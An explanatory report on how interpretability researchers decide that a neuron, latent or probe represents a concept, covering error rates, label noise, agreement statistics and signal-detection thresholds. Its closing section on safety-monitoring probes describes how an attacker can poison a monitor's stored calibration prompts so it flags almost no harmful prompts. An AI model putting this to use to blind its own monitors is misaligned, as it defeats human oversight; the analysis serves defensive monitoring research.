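# Deciding when a model component represents a concept: thresholds, error rates and evidence

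## What is being claimed, and the counts behind the claim

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Many of its findings link one internal number to one human concept. For example, researchers say that a neuron in an image network "represents" dogs because it takes high values on pictures of dogs, or that a direction inside a language model "represents" legal language because it takes high values on legal prose. Each such claim depends on cut-offs for how high a value has to be before it counts and how closely the values have to follow the concept. Researchers set many of these cut-offs by habit. Whether a cut-off is reasonable depends on what "represents" means in the claim, and it can mean quite different things.

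### Neurons, latents and directions

In this report, a component is any part of a network that gives one number per input. Neurons are the components a network already has. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A neuron's output is called its activation, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measure after the block's nonlinear step.

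Latents come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of latents, f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per latent, with the f_i as weights. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt vector and the total size of the latents, and the size penalty makes most latents zero on any given token. The paper's largest autoencoder, trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many papers call latents "features", a word that other papers reserve for the concept itself.

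A probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a concept from a layer's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those activations, which gives their position along one direction. The categories overlap: Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to k neurons, and a probe with k = 1 picks out a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note a practical difference in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*: autoencoders need a trained dictionary and probes need labelled examples, while neurons need neither. Neurons had lost favour as a unit of study but are again a viable option. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents.

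### Why one component may respond to several concepts

Neurons lost favour because many looked polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number h carries two concepts as h = f₁ − f₂. If each concept occurs independently in a share p = 0.01 of inputs, a readout that takes the positive part of h for the first concept and the negative part for the second fails only when both occur together, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. This readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's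 variance, or about 99%, while the best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing from the layer.

Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can also respond to two concepts when the concepts' directions don't overlap. The directions can be perpendicular to each other but at 45° to the neurons. Every neuron then responds to both concepts, and measuring along the concepts' directions instead would separate them completely.

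Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), thinks superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the classic examples, and blames flaws in the old network's architecture and weak tools. On this account, most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's response spreads to related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

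It also matters whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active on prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

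Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. How often a single component matches a single concept is still disputed, and these results don't settle it, so a researcher can't assume the match in advance.

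### What "represents" can claim

Someone who says that a component represents contract language may mean only that it tends to be active where contract language occurs. They may also mean that it responds to little else, or that later steps of the model's computation depend on it.

The first claim can require very little. In the least demanding sense of "represents" that *Use and usability* (2026) sets out, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, even if nothing uses that information. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. By that standard, a great many components represent contract language, most of them weakly.

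Templeton and colleagues used a harder test for latents such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They tried to show that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, which they call specificity, and that intervening on the latent changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. To test specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate activating text from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Neither part of the test measures how often the latent is inactive when the concept is present. A latent active on only half of all passages about the bridge could pass both parts, because reading the passages on which it is active doesn't show that it misses the other half.

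Neuroscientists also have trouble with the verb "represent". In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) split it into sensitivity (the response carries information about the feature), specificity (little besides the feature changes the response), invariance (other features make no difference once the feature is fixed) and functionality (the brain uses the response). Their toy case shows why specificity is hard to establish. If every red apple in an experiment is ripe and every green one is unripe, a response to colour looks the same as a response to ripeness. To separate the two, the experiment has to vary colour and ripeness independently, for instance by including apples that are still green when ripe. Similarly, a latent that seems to respond to contracts may actually respond to numbered clauses, and a probing dataset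 (the inputs on which researchers compare component and concept) can't reveal this if the two always occur together.

The literature is divided on whether a component must be used by the model to represent a concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) includes use in its definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Harding (2023), whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, also requires use, and adds that the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper drops that last criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The criterion still matters in practice, because a component that activates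 when the concept is absent is making an error only if it represents that concept. Otherwise, the researcher has mislabelled the component.

Most announcements would do better to name their claim and match the evidence to it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, grade the evidence separately for four claims about a latent:

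| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits the latent | Selected activating examples only | The description predicts activity on unseen inputs, positive and negative | Hard negatives and counterexamples; the description separates the latent from similar ones |
| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | Correlation on the training data | Held-out performance against a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration; matched supervision; checks for confounding and leaked data |
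| The latent has a role in the mechanism | Coactivation, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Semantic counterfactuals; controls for reconstruction error; tests of alternative pathways |
| The latent gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other capabilities | Matched baselines; measures of robustness, side effects and persistence |

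Hard negatives are inputs that resemble the concept but lack it, such as a news story about a contract dispute. A label starts in the weak column of the first row if a researcher wrote it after reading the passages that most strongly activate the latent. Good evidence in one row doesn't count as good evidence in another. As Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, a useful predictor "need not identify a variable the source model uses."

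### The two-by-two table

The evidence for the first two claims consists of four counts. In an invented example, a probing dataset holds 100,000 passages, and 1,000 of them contain contract language, a base rate of 1%. Latent A is active on 1,200 passages, 800 of which contain contract language. Latent B is active on 5,000 passages, 950 of which contain it.

| | Contract language present (1,000) | Contract language absent (99,000) |
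|---|---|---|
| A active | 800 hits | 400 false alarms |
| A inactive | 200 misses | 98,600 correct rejections |
| B active | 950 hits | 4,050 false alarms |
| B inactive | 50 misses | 94,950 correct rejections |

Three rates follow, each with its own denominator:

| Rate | Definition | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ all passages with the concept | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all passages without the concept | 0.0040 | 0.0409 |
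| Precision | hits ÷ all passages on which the latent is active | 0.67 | 0.19 |

B's false-alarm rate is only about 4%, but it applies to 99,000 passages. The false alarms outnumber the hits by more than four to one, so a passage that activates B probably has no contract language in it.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. With base rate π, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, precision equals πh ÷ (πh + (1 − π)f). Suppose the researchers had instead built a balanced dataset, with 1,000 contract passages and 1,000 others drawn at random from the same source. B would have about 41 false alarms, and its precision would rise from 0.19 to 0.96 without any change in the latent.

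The word "specificity" has at least three meanings, which give very different values on the same four counts. In medical testing it is the share of negatives that test negative, which is 0.996 for A and 0.959 for B. Templeton and colleagues use the word for something closest to precision, which is 0.67 for A and 0.19 for B. Pohl and colleagues, who warn against confusing their terms with the medical ones, divide the mutual information between feature and response by the entropy of the response. Mutual information is how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and entropy is total uncertainty. If each latent is treated as simply active or inactive, their specificity is 0.52 for A and 0.14 for B. Their sensitivity divides the same information by the entropy of the feature. It is higher for A (0.61) than for B (0.49), although B has the higher hit rate, because B's many false alarms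 make its activity a poor guide to whether a passage contains contract language.

The counts don't establish which of the two latents, if either, represents contract language. B is active on nearly all of the contract passages, but it may well represent something broader, such as formal legal writing in general. A is a much better sign that contract language is present, but it is inactive on a fifth of the contract passages, and a third of its activity is on other text. The two also overlap heavily, since at least 750 of the 1,000 contract passages must activate both. Testing whether the model uses A or B requires an intervention, because the counts only measure when each latent is active.

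### Three decisions

Three separate decisions stand between raw activations and an announcement about A or B, and each has its own cut-off.

One question is whether the component is active on a given input. The count of 1,200 passages for latent A depends on an activation threshold, which may be zero or higher. Raising the threshold never increases the number of hits or false alarms. Signal detection theory treats the position of the threshold separately from d′, the distance between the activations with and without the concept.

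Another question is whether the component matches the concept. To answer it, the researcher computes a score from the four counts, such as precision or intersection over union (IoU), and compares it with a declaration cut-off. The choice of score alone can decide the outcome. For example, A is accepted and B rejected if precision must be at least 0.5, but the result reverses if the hit rate must be at least 0.9.

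The last is which matches to announce after a search. In the invented case, the researchers found A and B by comparing 16,384 latents with 500 concepts, which makes 8,192,000 pairs. In a search of that size, a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance of arising in any single pair would be expected about eight times. Even when every match is sound, selecting which ones to show can make a method look better than it is. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the latents in prominent demonstrations may not be representative of the rest. Templeton and colleagues said they chose the four latents in their own showcase, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because they were straightforward to interpret.

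## Checking the concept labels

In the counts for latents A and B, we assumed that exactly 1,000 of the 100,000 passages contain contract language. In practice, a labeller has to judge each passage and makes mistakes. When the concept is rare, half of even a very careful labeller's positive labels can be wrong.

### Where labels come from

Reusing labels that people made for another purpose takes the least work. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares latents with human annotations of whether each image has each attribute. But a dataset covers only the concepts its makers thought of. Methods that take their concepts from Broden, a widely used annotated image collection, did poorly in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), probably because Broden has no labels for things like animal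 species.

Klotz and colleagues also generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. The label comes from the instruction given to the generator. Since the rest of the image stays the same, a pair can also separate a concept from whatever usually accompanies it. This works only if the generator makes the requested change and no other. If it also changes the wings when asked for a striped belly, the pair can't separate the effect of the belly from that of the wings.

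Crowd workers can label any concept that a short phrase can describe, but early studies didn't ask them to do this. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) showed three raters the ten images that most activated a neuron and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with the neuron's description. This produces no labels for other images, so it can't reveal misses. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave workers a description and 15 images at a time, and asked them to select the images that contained the concept.

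The remaining option is to have another model label the passages, much as Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate activating text. A model can label 100,000 passages, which few human teams have the resources to do.

### Measuring agreement

The usual check is to have two people label the same inputs and compare. Raw agreement flatters them, because two raters who say "no" to almost everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

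κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of inputs on which the raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own proportion of yes answers but assigned them to inputs at random. If the proportions are y₁ and y₂, then P_e = y₁y₂ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂). The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

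α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

For yes/no labels, D_o is the share of pairs of ratings of the same input that disagree, and D_e is the share expected after shuffling all the ratings together. With n ratings, of which n₁ are yes and n₀ are no, D_e = 2n₁n₀ ÷ (n(n − 1)). *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends alpha as the standard measure because it accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. This suits crowd work, where few raters label every input.

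Researchers then usually translate the agreement score into a word. The best-known bands for kappa, from Landis and Koch, are "moderate" for 0.41–0.60, "substantial" for 0.61–0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. For alpha, researchers customarily rely on data that score 0.8 or above and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

These bands are conventions. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for where they put the boundaries, and others put them elsewhere. An alpha of 0.62 counts as "good" in *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Spanish version of the SBAR-LA*, a nursing study, but is below the acceptable minimum in *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*. Equally accurate raters can also get kappas in different bands, depending on the number of categories. Two raters who are each right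 85% of the time, with errors spread evenly, get a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten.

Neither coefficient measures accuracy, either. If both raters mistake every numbered list for a contract, they will agree perfectly about those lists.

### Why kappa falls when the concept is rare

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give two tables of 100 items in which the raters agree on 90. In the first, they agree on 85 yeses and 5 noes, and kappa is 0.44. In the second, all 90 agreements are yeses, and kappa is −0.05, which means agreement is slightly below the level expected by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Labels for most concepts in a probing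 dataset are far more unbalanced than that.

The contract example shows the mechanism. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity of 95% (they say yes to 95% of the passages with contract language) and a specificity of 99% (they say no to 99% of the rest), and their errors are independent. At a 1% base rate they should label the 100,000 passages roughly like this:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
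|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 912 | 1,028 |
| First rater: no | 1,028 | 97,032 |

The two raters disagree on only 2.1% of passages. But each answers no 98% of the time, so they would disagree on only 3.8% by chance. Their disagreement is more than half the chance rate, and kappa is 0.46.

Statisticians have proposed several remedies. PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 2P_o − 1, where P_o is the observed agreement. Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is small when one answer dominates. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. An older suggestion is to report agreement on yeses and noes separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both raters marked yes, divided by the total number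 of yeses they gave.

The same two raters get these scores at two base rates:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| PABAK | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| B-statistic | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Share of one rater's yeses that are wrong | 1% | 51% |

The last row is a good reason to be wary of the remedies, since AC1 rises to 0.98 even as half the positive labels become wrong. Kappa falls although the raters are equally skilled in both columns, so it is fair to criticize it as a measure of rater competence. But that fall is useful when deciding whether the labels are fit to test a latent against. For rare concepts, positive agreement is probably the most useful of these numbers to report, along with the raw table.

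Switching coefficients can also change the verbal band for the same ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, agreement between one pair of clinicians' diagnoses was 0.565 by kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 by AC1 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1.

### What wrong labels do to a component's score

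If one of these raters is the only labeller, the rater correctly marks 950 of the 1,000 contract passages and wrongly marks 990 (1%) of the other 99,000. That makes 1,940 positive labels, of which 51% are wrong.

Suppose a component is active on exactly the 1,000 true contract passages. Of these, 950 have a positive label, and 1,990 passages in total either activate the component or have a positive label. The component's IoU is 950 divided by 1,990, or 0.48, so a researcher using a cut-off of 0.5 would reject it even though it identifies contract passages perfectly.

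The damage is uneven. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with what activates the component, the scores change as follows:

| Component | Precision, true → measured | Hit rate, true → measured | IoU, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.48 |
| Latent A | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.39 | 0.57 → 0.32 |
| Latent B | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.49 | 0.19 → 0.16 |

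The rater's 990 false positives roughly halve the hit rate because they increase its denominator, but they barely change precision because few of them are among the passages that activate the component.

Labelling errors can also make a component look better than it is. Suppose the labeller's false positives included all 400 passages on which A gives false alarms, perhaps because numbered clauses cause both errors. A's measured precision would then be 0.97 instead of 0.67. This case is more worrying because nothing in the counts would look wrong.

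At a 1% base rate, a labeller with 95% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.9% to keep false positives below a tenth of its positive labels. Few labellers are that good, but a careful reader can recheck the 1,940 passages labelled positive without rereading the other 98,060. If this removes all the false positives, the perfect component's IoU rises to 0.95.

### Correcting for a known error rate

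If the labeller's error rates are known, a researcher can also work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the short derivation. Let θ be the true base rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The share of inputs labelled positive is then p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

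In the example, p is 0.0194, so θ = 0.0094 ÷ 0.94 = 0.01, which is right.

The formula can also correct a component's scores when applied separately to the inputs that activate the component and to the rest. The labeller marks 764 of the 1,200 passages that activate A, or 63.7%, which corrects to 66.7%, A's true precision. It marks 1,176 of the other 98,800, which corrects to 200, the true number of misses. This assumes that the labeller errs at the same rates in both groups, which is false when the labeller and the component make the same mistake, as with numbered clauses.

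The correction fails most easily when positives are rare, because it then subtracts two small and nearly equal numbers. Suppose the researcher estimates specificity from 100 passages known to lack the concept. If the true specificity is 99%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors, which makes the corrected base rate 2%, twice the true rate. There is a 26% chance of seeing two or more errors, which makes the corrected rate negative. A's precision is much less sensitive to errors in the specificity estimate. If specificity is wrongly set at 98.5%, the precision still corrects to 0.66, while the estimated number of misses falls below zero.

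*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language-model judge to check whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which removes impossible values but doesn't make the estimates accurate. It also resamples sensitivity and specificity along with the data 10,000 times, which is more useful because its confidence intervals then include the uncertainty about the judge.

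The denominator also shrinks toward zero as q₀ + q₁ approaches 1 and the labels carry less information about the concept. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the intervals can then widen sharply. It also considers PPI++, an estimator that avoids this division. PPI++ starts from the base rate that humans found in a checked sample, then adds a weighted difference between the judge's positive rate on the full data and its positive rate on that sample. Rare concepts are hard for this method too, since a random sample of 500 passages would contain only about five with contract language.

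### Combining noisy crowd ratings

Oikarinen and colleagues' study (CVPR 2026) is a good test of how useful cheap ratings can be. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per description, so they had to rely on careless raters and a small number of images.

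To measure carelessness, the researchers first had nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each of 600 images for 10 neurons in the image network ResNet-50. The workers' answers differed from the dataset's own labels about 23% of the time. An earlier version of the study found 13%, using five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". Some of the differences may come from errors in the dataset's labels. Still, agreement among the workers was only 0.40 on Fleiss's kappa (the version of kappa for several raters), compared with 0.77 among three of the researchers who did the task themselves.

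If a 23% error rate applied equally to examples with and without the concept, it would be too high to label a concept with a 1% base rate reliably. About 97% of a single rater's positive labels would be wrong, and a majority vote of three independent raters would only lower that to 94%.

They instead gave each image a probability that the concept is present. The calculation starts with the prior odds. If raters err at rate η, each yes multiplies the odds by (1 − η) ÷ η and each no divides them by the same factor, which is 3.35 for η = 0.23. With a prior of 5%, two yeses and a no give a probability of 15%, although a majority vote would have recorded a yes. Three yeses give 66%. A version that let the error rate vary by image and concept did slightly worse, even though a single rate for all images is crude.

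The prior can also come from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. If the SigLIP prior is 90%, the same two yeses and a no raise the probability to 97%. The researchers also used SigLIP to help choose which images to show, favouring those likely to affect the correlation, and then reweighted the results to undo the bias. They estimate that choosing images this way cut the number needed about 13-fold, and that the better aggregation cut the ratings per image about threefold.

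The main study covered 1,000 neuron–description pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, and cost $2,160. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2.

That figure depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings. For the second network they tested, a vision transformer, Linear Explanations scored 0.12 with majority voting, 0.10 with the flat 5% prior and 0.25 with the SigLIP prior. Whether the descriptions passed a fixed cut-off between those values would depend as much on the aggregation method as on the neurons. Using the SigLIP prior is also somewhat circular, because this version of Linear Explanations had used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. With the flat prior, its lead over the runner-up on the vision transformer was well within noise (p = 0.43). The ranking of description methods was fairly stable across aggregation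 methods, so the study is better evidence about which description method is best than about how good any description is.

### Model judges

For images, using the model SigLIP without human raters gave only about 15% more error than the human study. It matched purely human labelling with about 800 ratings per description.

Individual concepts vary widely around that average. For 1,059 of 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons, SigLIP ranked an image with the neuron's concept above one without it in at least 99% of pairs. For 217 neurons, it did so in 60% of pairs or fewer, where guessing would give 50%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough reason to trust it on a particular concept.

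Two language-model judges with published error counts were used for tasks similar to concept labelling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used one to decide whether items from two reviews of the same paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). If a judge with the same error rates labelled a concept present in 1% of examples, 78% of its positive labels would still be wrong.

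The catalogue judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These partly cancelled, so its estimate of the overall rate was off by 4 percentage points. But when the labels have to match a latent input by input, both kinds of error lower the score. On one of the catalogues, a simple word-matching rule did slightly better than the judge. The human checkers could also see the judge's verdict as they worked, which biases them towards agreeing with it, as acknowledged in the paper.

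A researcher who wants to use a judge for contract language would do better to test it on that concept, including many passages that resemble contract language but aren't, and to hide its verdicts from the people checking them. Most of the passages checked should not contain the concept. Showing with 95% confidence that the judge reaches the 99.9% specificity needed here requires about 3,000 such passages with no errors.

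## Deciding when a component counts as active

The counts for latents A and B depend on the activation threshold, so the two latents could look very different only because researchers set different thresholds for them. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and entered psychology in the 1950s, provides a way to check whether this explains the difference.

### Two distributions and a threshold

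Plotting a component's activations separately for passages with and without the concept usually gives two overlapping humps, with the "present" hump further to the right. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people scowl more, but people also scowl when they concentrate, so the same scowl can come from either group. The observer has to choose a criterion, the intensity above which to answer "angry". A higher criterion gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

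The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation. The hit rate and false-alarm rate then determine the distance between the centres of the humps, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The same two rates also give the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the humps:

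c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means a conservative threshold, above the midpoint. The two latents score as follows:

| | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.84 | −2.65 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 1.64 | −1.74 | 3.4 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A and B separate contract passages from the rest almost equally well. They differ mainly in how strict their thresholds are, although A's precision is more than three times B's. If B's threshold were raised until its false-alarm rate matched A's, the theory predicts that B would have a hit rate of 0.77 and a precision of 0.66. B's low precision is therefore weak evidence that B represents something broader than contract language, since a higher threshold might remove most of the difference.

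The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept has a higher activation than a random passage without it. With equal variances and a d′ of 3.5, AUROC is 0.993. AUROC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen, so a component with a high AUROC can still have a precision of 0.19 in use.

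d′ has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (Reith and Wandell, 2019) measures d′ for image networks and avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of inputs over which they are counted. This keeps d′ finite but makes it depend on the size of the dataset. If A had no false alarms, its d′ would be 5.3 with the 99,000 passages but 4.1 with only 1,000.

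Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used d′ and c to study when language models decide to act. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool when it should, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, and Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples. The two models are about equally good at distinguishing when a call is needed, but gemma-2-9b needs to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

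They also tried to shift the criterion (c) without changing sensitivity (d′). Adding a fixed direction to the activations of Mistral-Small-24B raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and moved c from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three points. This doesn't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because they only considered steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Better evidence comes from four models that they trained to imitate steered copies of themselves. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, and sensitivity on held-out questions didn't change significantly in any, although for two the data couldn't rule out a modest change.

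Dong and colleagues warn that a c computed from yes/no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. They built a separate test with a fixed scale of evidence, and the models' criteria on it were essentially uncorrelated with their c on When2Call (r = −0.01). The same caution applies to components. If most of the 99,000 other passages were news stories about contract disputes, latent A's d′ and c would probably both change, even though the latent is the same.

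### The best threshold for given costs

The best threshold depends on how common the concept is and how much each error costs. Let f₁(x) be the density of activation x among passages with the concept, f₀(x) its density among the others, and π the base rate. At activation x, passages with and without the concept occur in the ratio πf₁(x) to (1 − π)f₀(x). Counting x as active incurs the cost of a false alarm for every passage without the concept, and counting it as inactive incurs the cost of a miss for every passage with it. Active is the cheaper choice when

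f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x) > (share absent ÷ share present) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an activation of x favours the concept. Call the right side β. If both humps are normal with equal variances, and x counts standard deviations from the centre of the "absent" hump, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β gives the threshold:

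x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

With equal costs and a balanced dataset, β is 1 and the best threshold is the midpoint, which is 1.75 for a d′ of 3.5. At a 1% base rate β is 99, and the threshold rises to 1.75 + 4.60/3.5, or 3.06. The table gives the results at a 1% base rate for these thresholds and two others:

| Reason for the threshold | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
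| Midpoint (best for a balanced dataset) | 1.75 | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.19 |
| A miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm | 2.21 | 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate fixed at 1% | 2.33 | 0.88 | 0.010 | 0.47 |
| Equal costs | 3.06 | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

In 100,000 passages, the midpoint produces about 4,000 errors, while the threshold of 3.06 produces about 440. Someone who tunes a threshold on a balanced dataset and applies it to ordinary text can make about nine times as many errors as necessary.

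The formula can also be used to calculate how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be best. Under the same assumptions, A's threshold is best if a miss is about 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is best if a miss is about 84 times as bad. A researcher who took both thresholds from a default setting has in effect weighted errors very differently for A and B.

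### Fixing the false-alarm rate

Researchers often can't put numbers on the base rate or on how bad each kind of error is. In that case, they usually fix the false-alarm rate and accept whatever hit rate follows. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the lemma that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible hit rate for any chosen false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold requires only inputs without the concept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines it as τ = Q₁₋α, the score that only a share α of harmless prompts exceed.

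The approach suits probes that monitor a language model for dangerous requests, since nearly all requests are harmless. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags would be correct. They conclude that the probe can't be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that much higher false-alarm rates are acceptable when a flag only triggers a further check.

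A false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of input used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate. With its threshold set this way, a linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users.

The rate can also drift when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probes and thresholds, then updated the underlying model. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, equivalent to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in the harmless scores. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because the updates moved the scores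 of harmful and harmless prompts together, so checking AUROC alone would have missed these changes in the false-alarm rate.

Shire and Kim corrected the threshold without new labels. They scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to target in all nine tests of their first phase. But the threshold then depends on very few prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, it sits at about the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who plants ten high-scoring harmful prompts in the store can raise it sharply. When Shire and Kim did this, the monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

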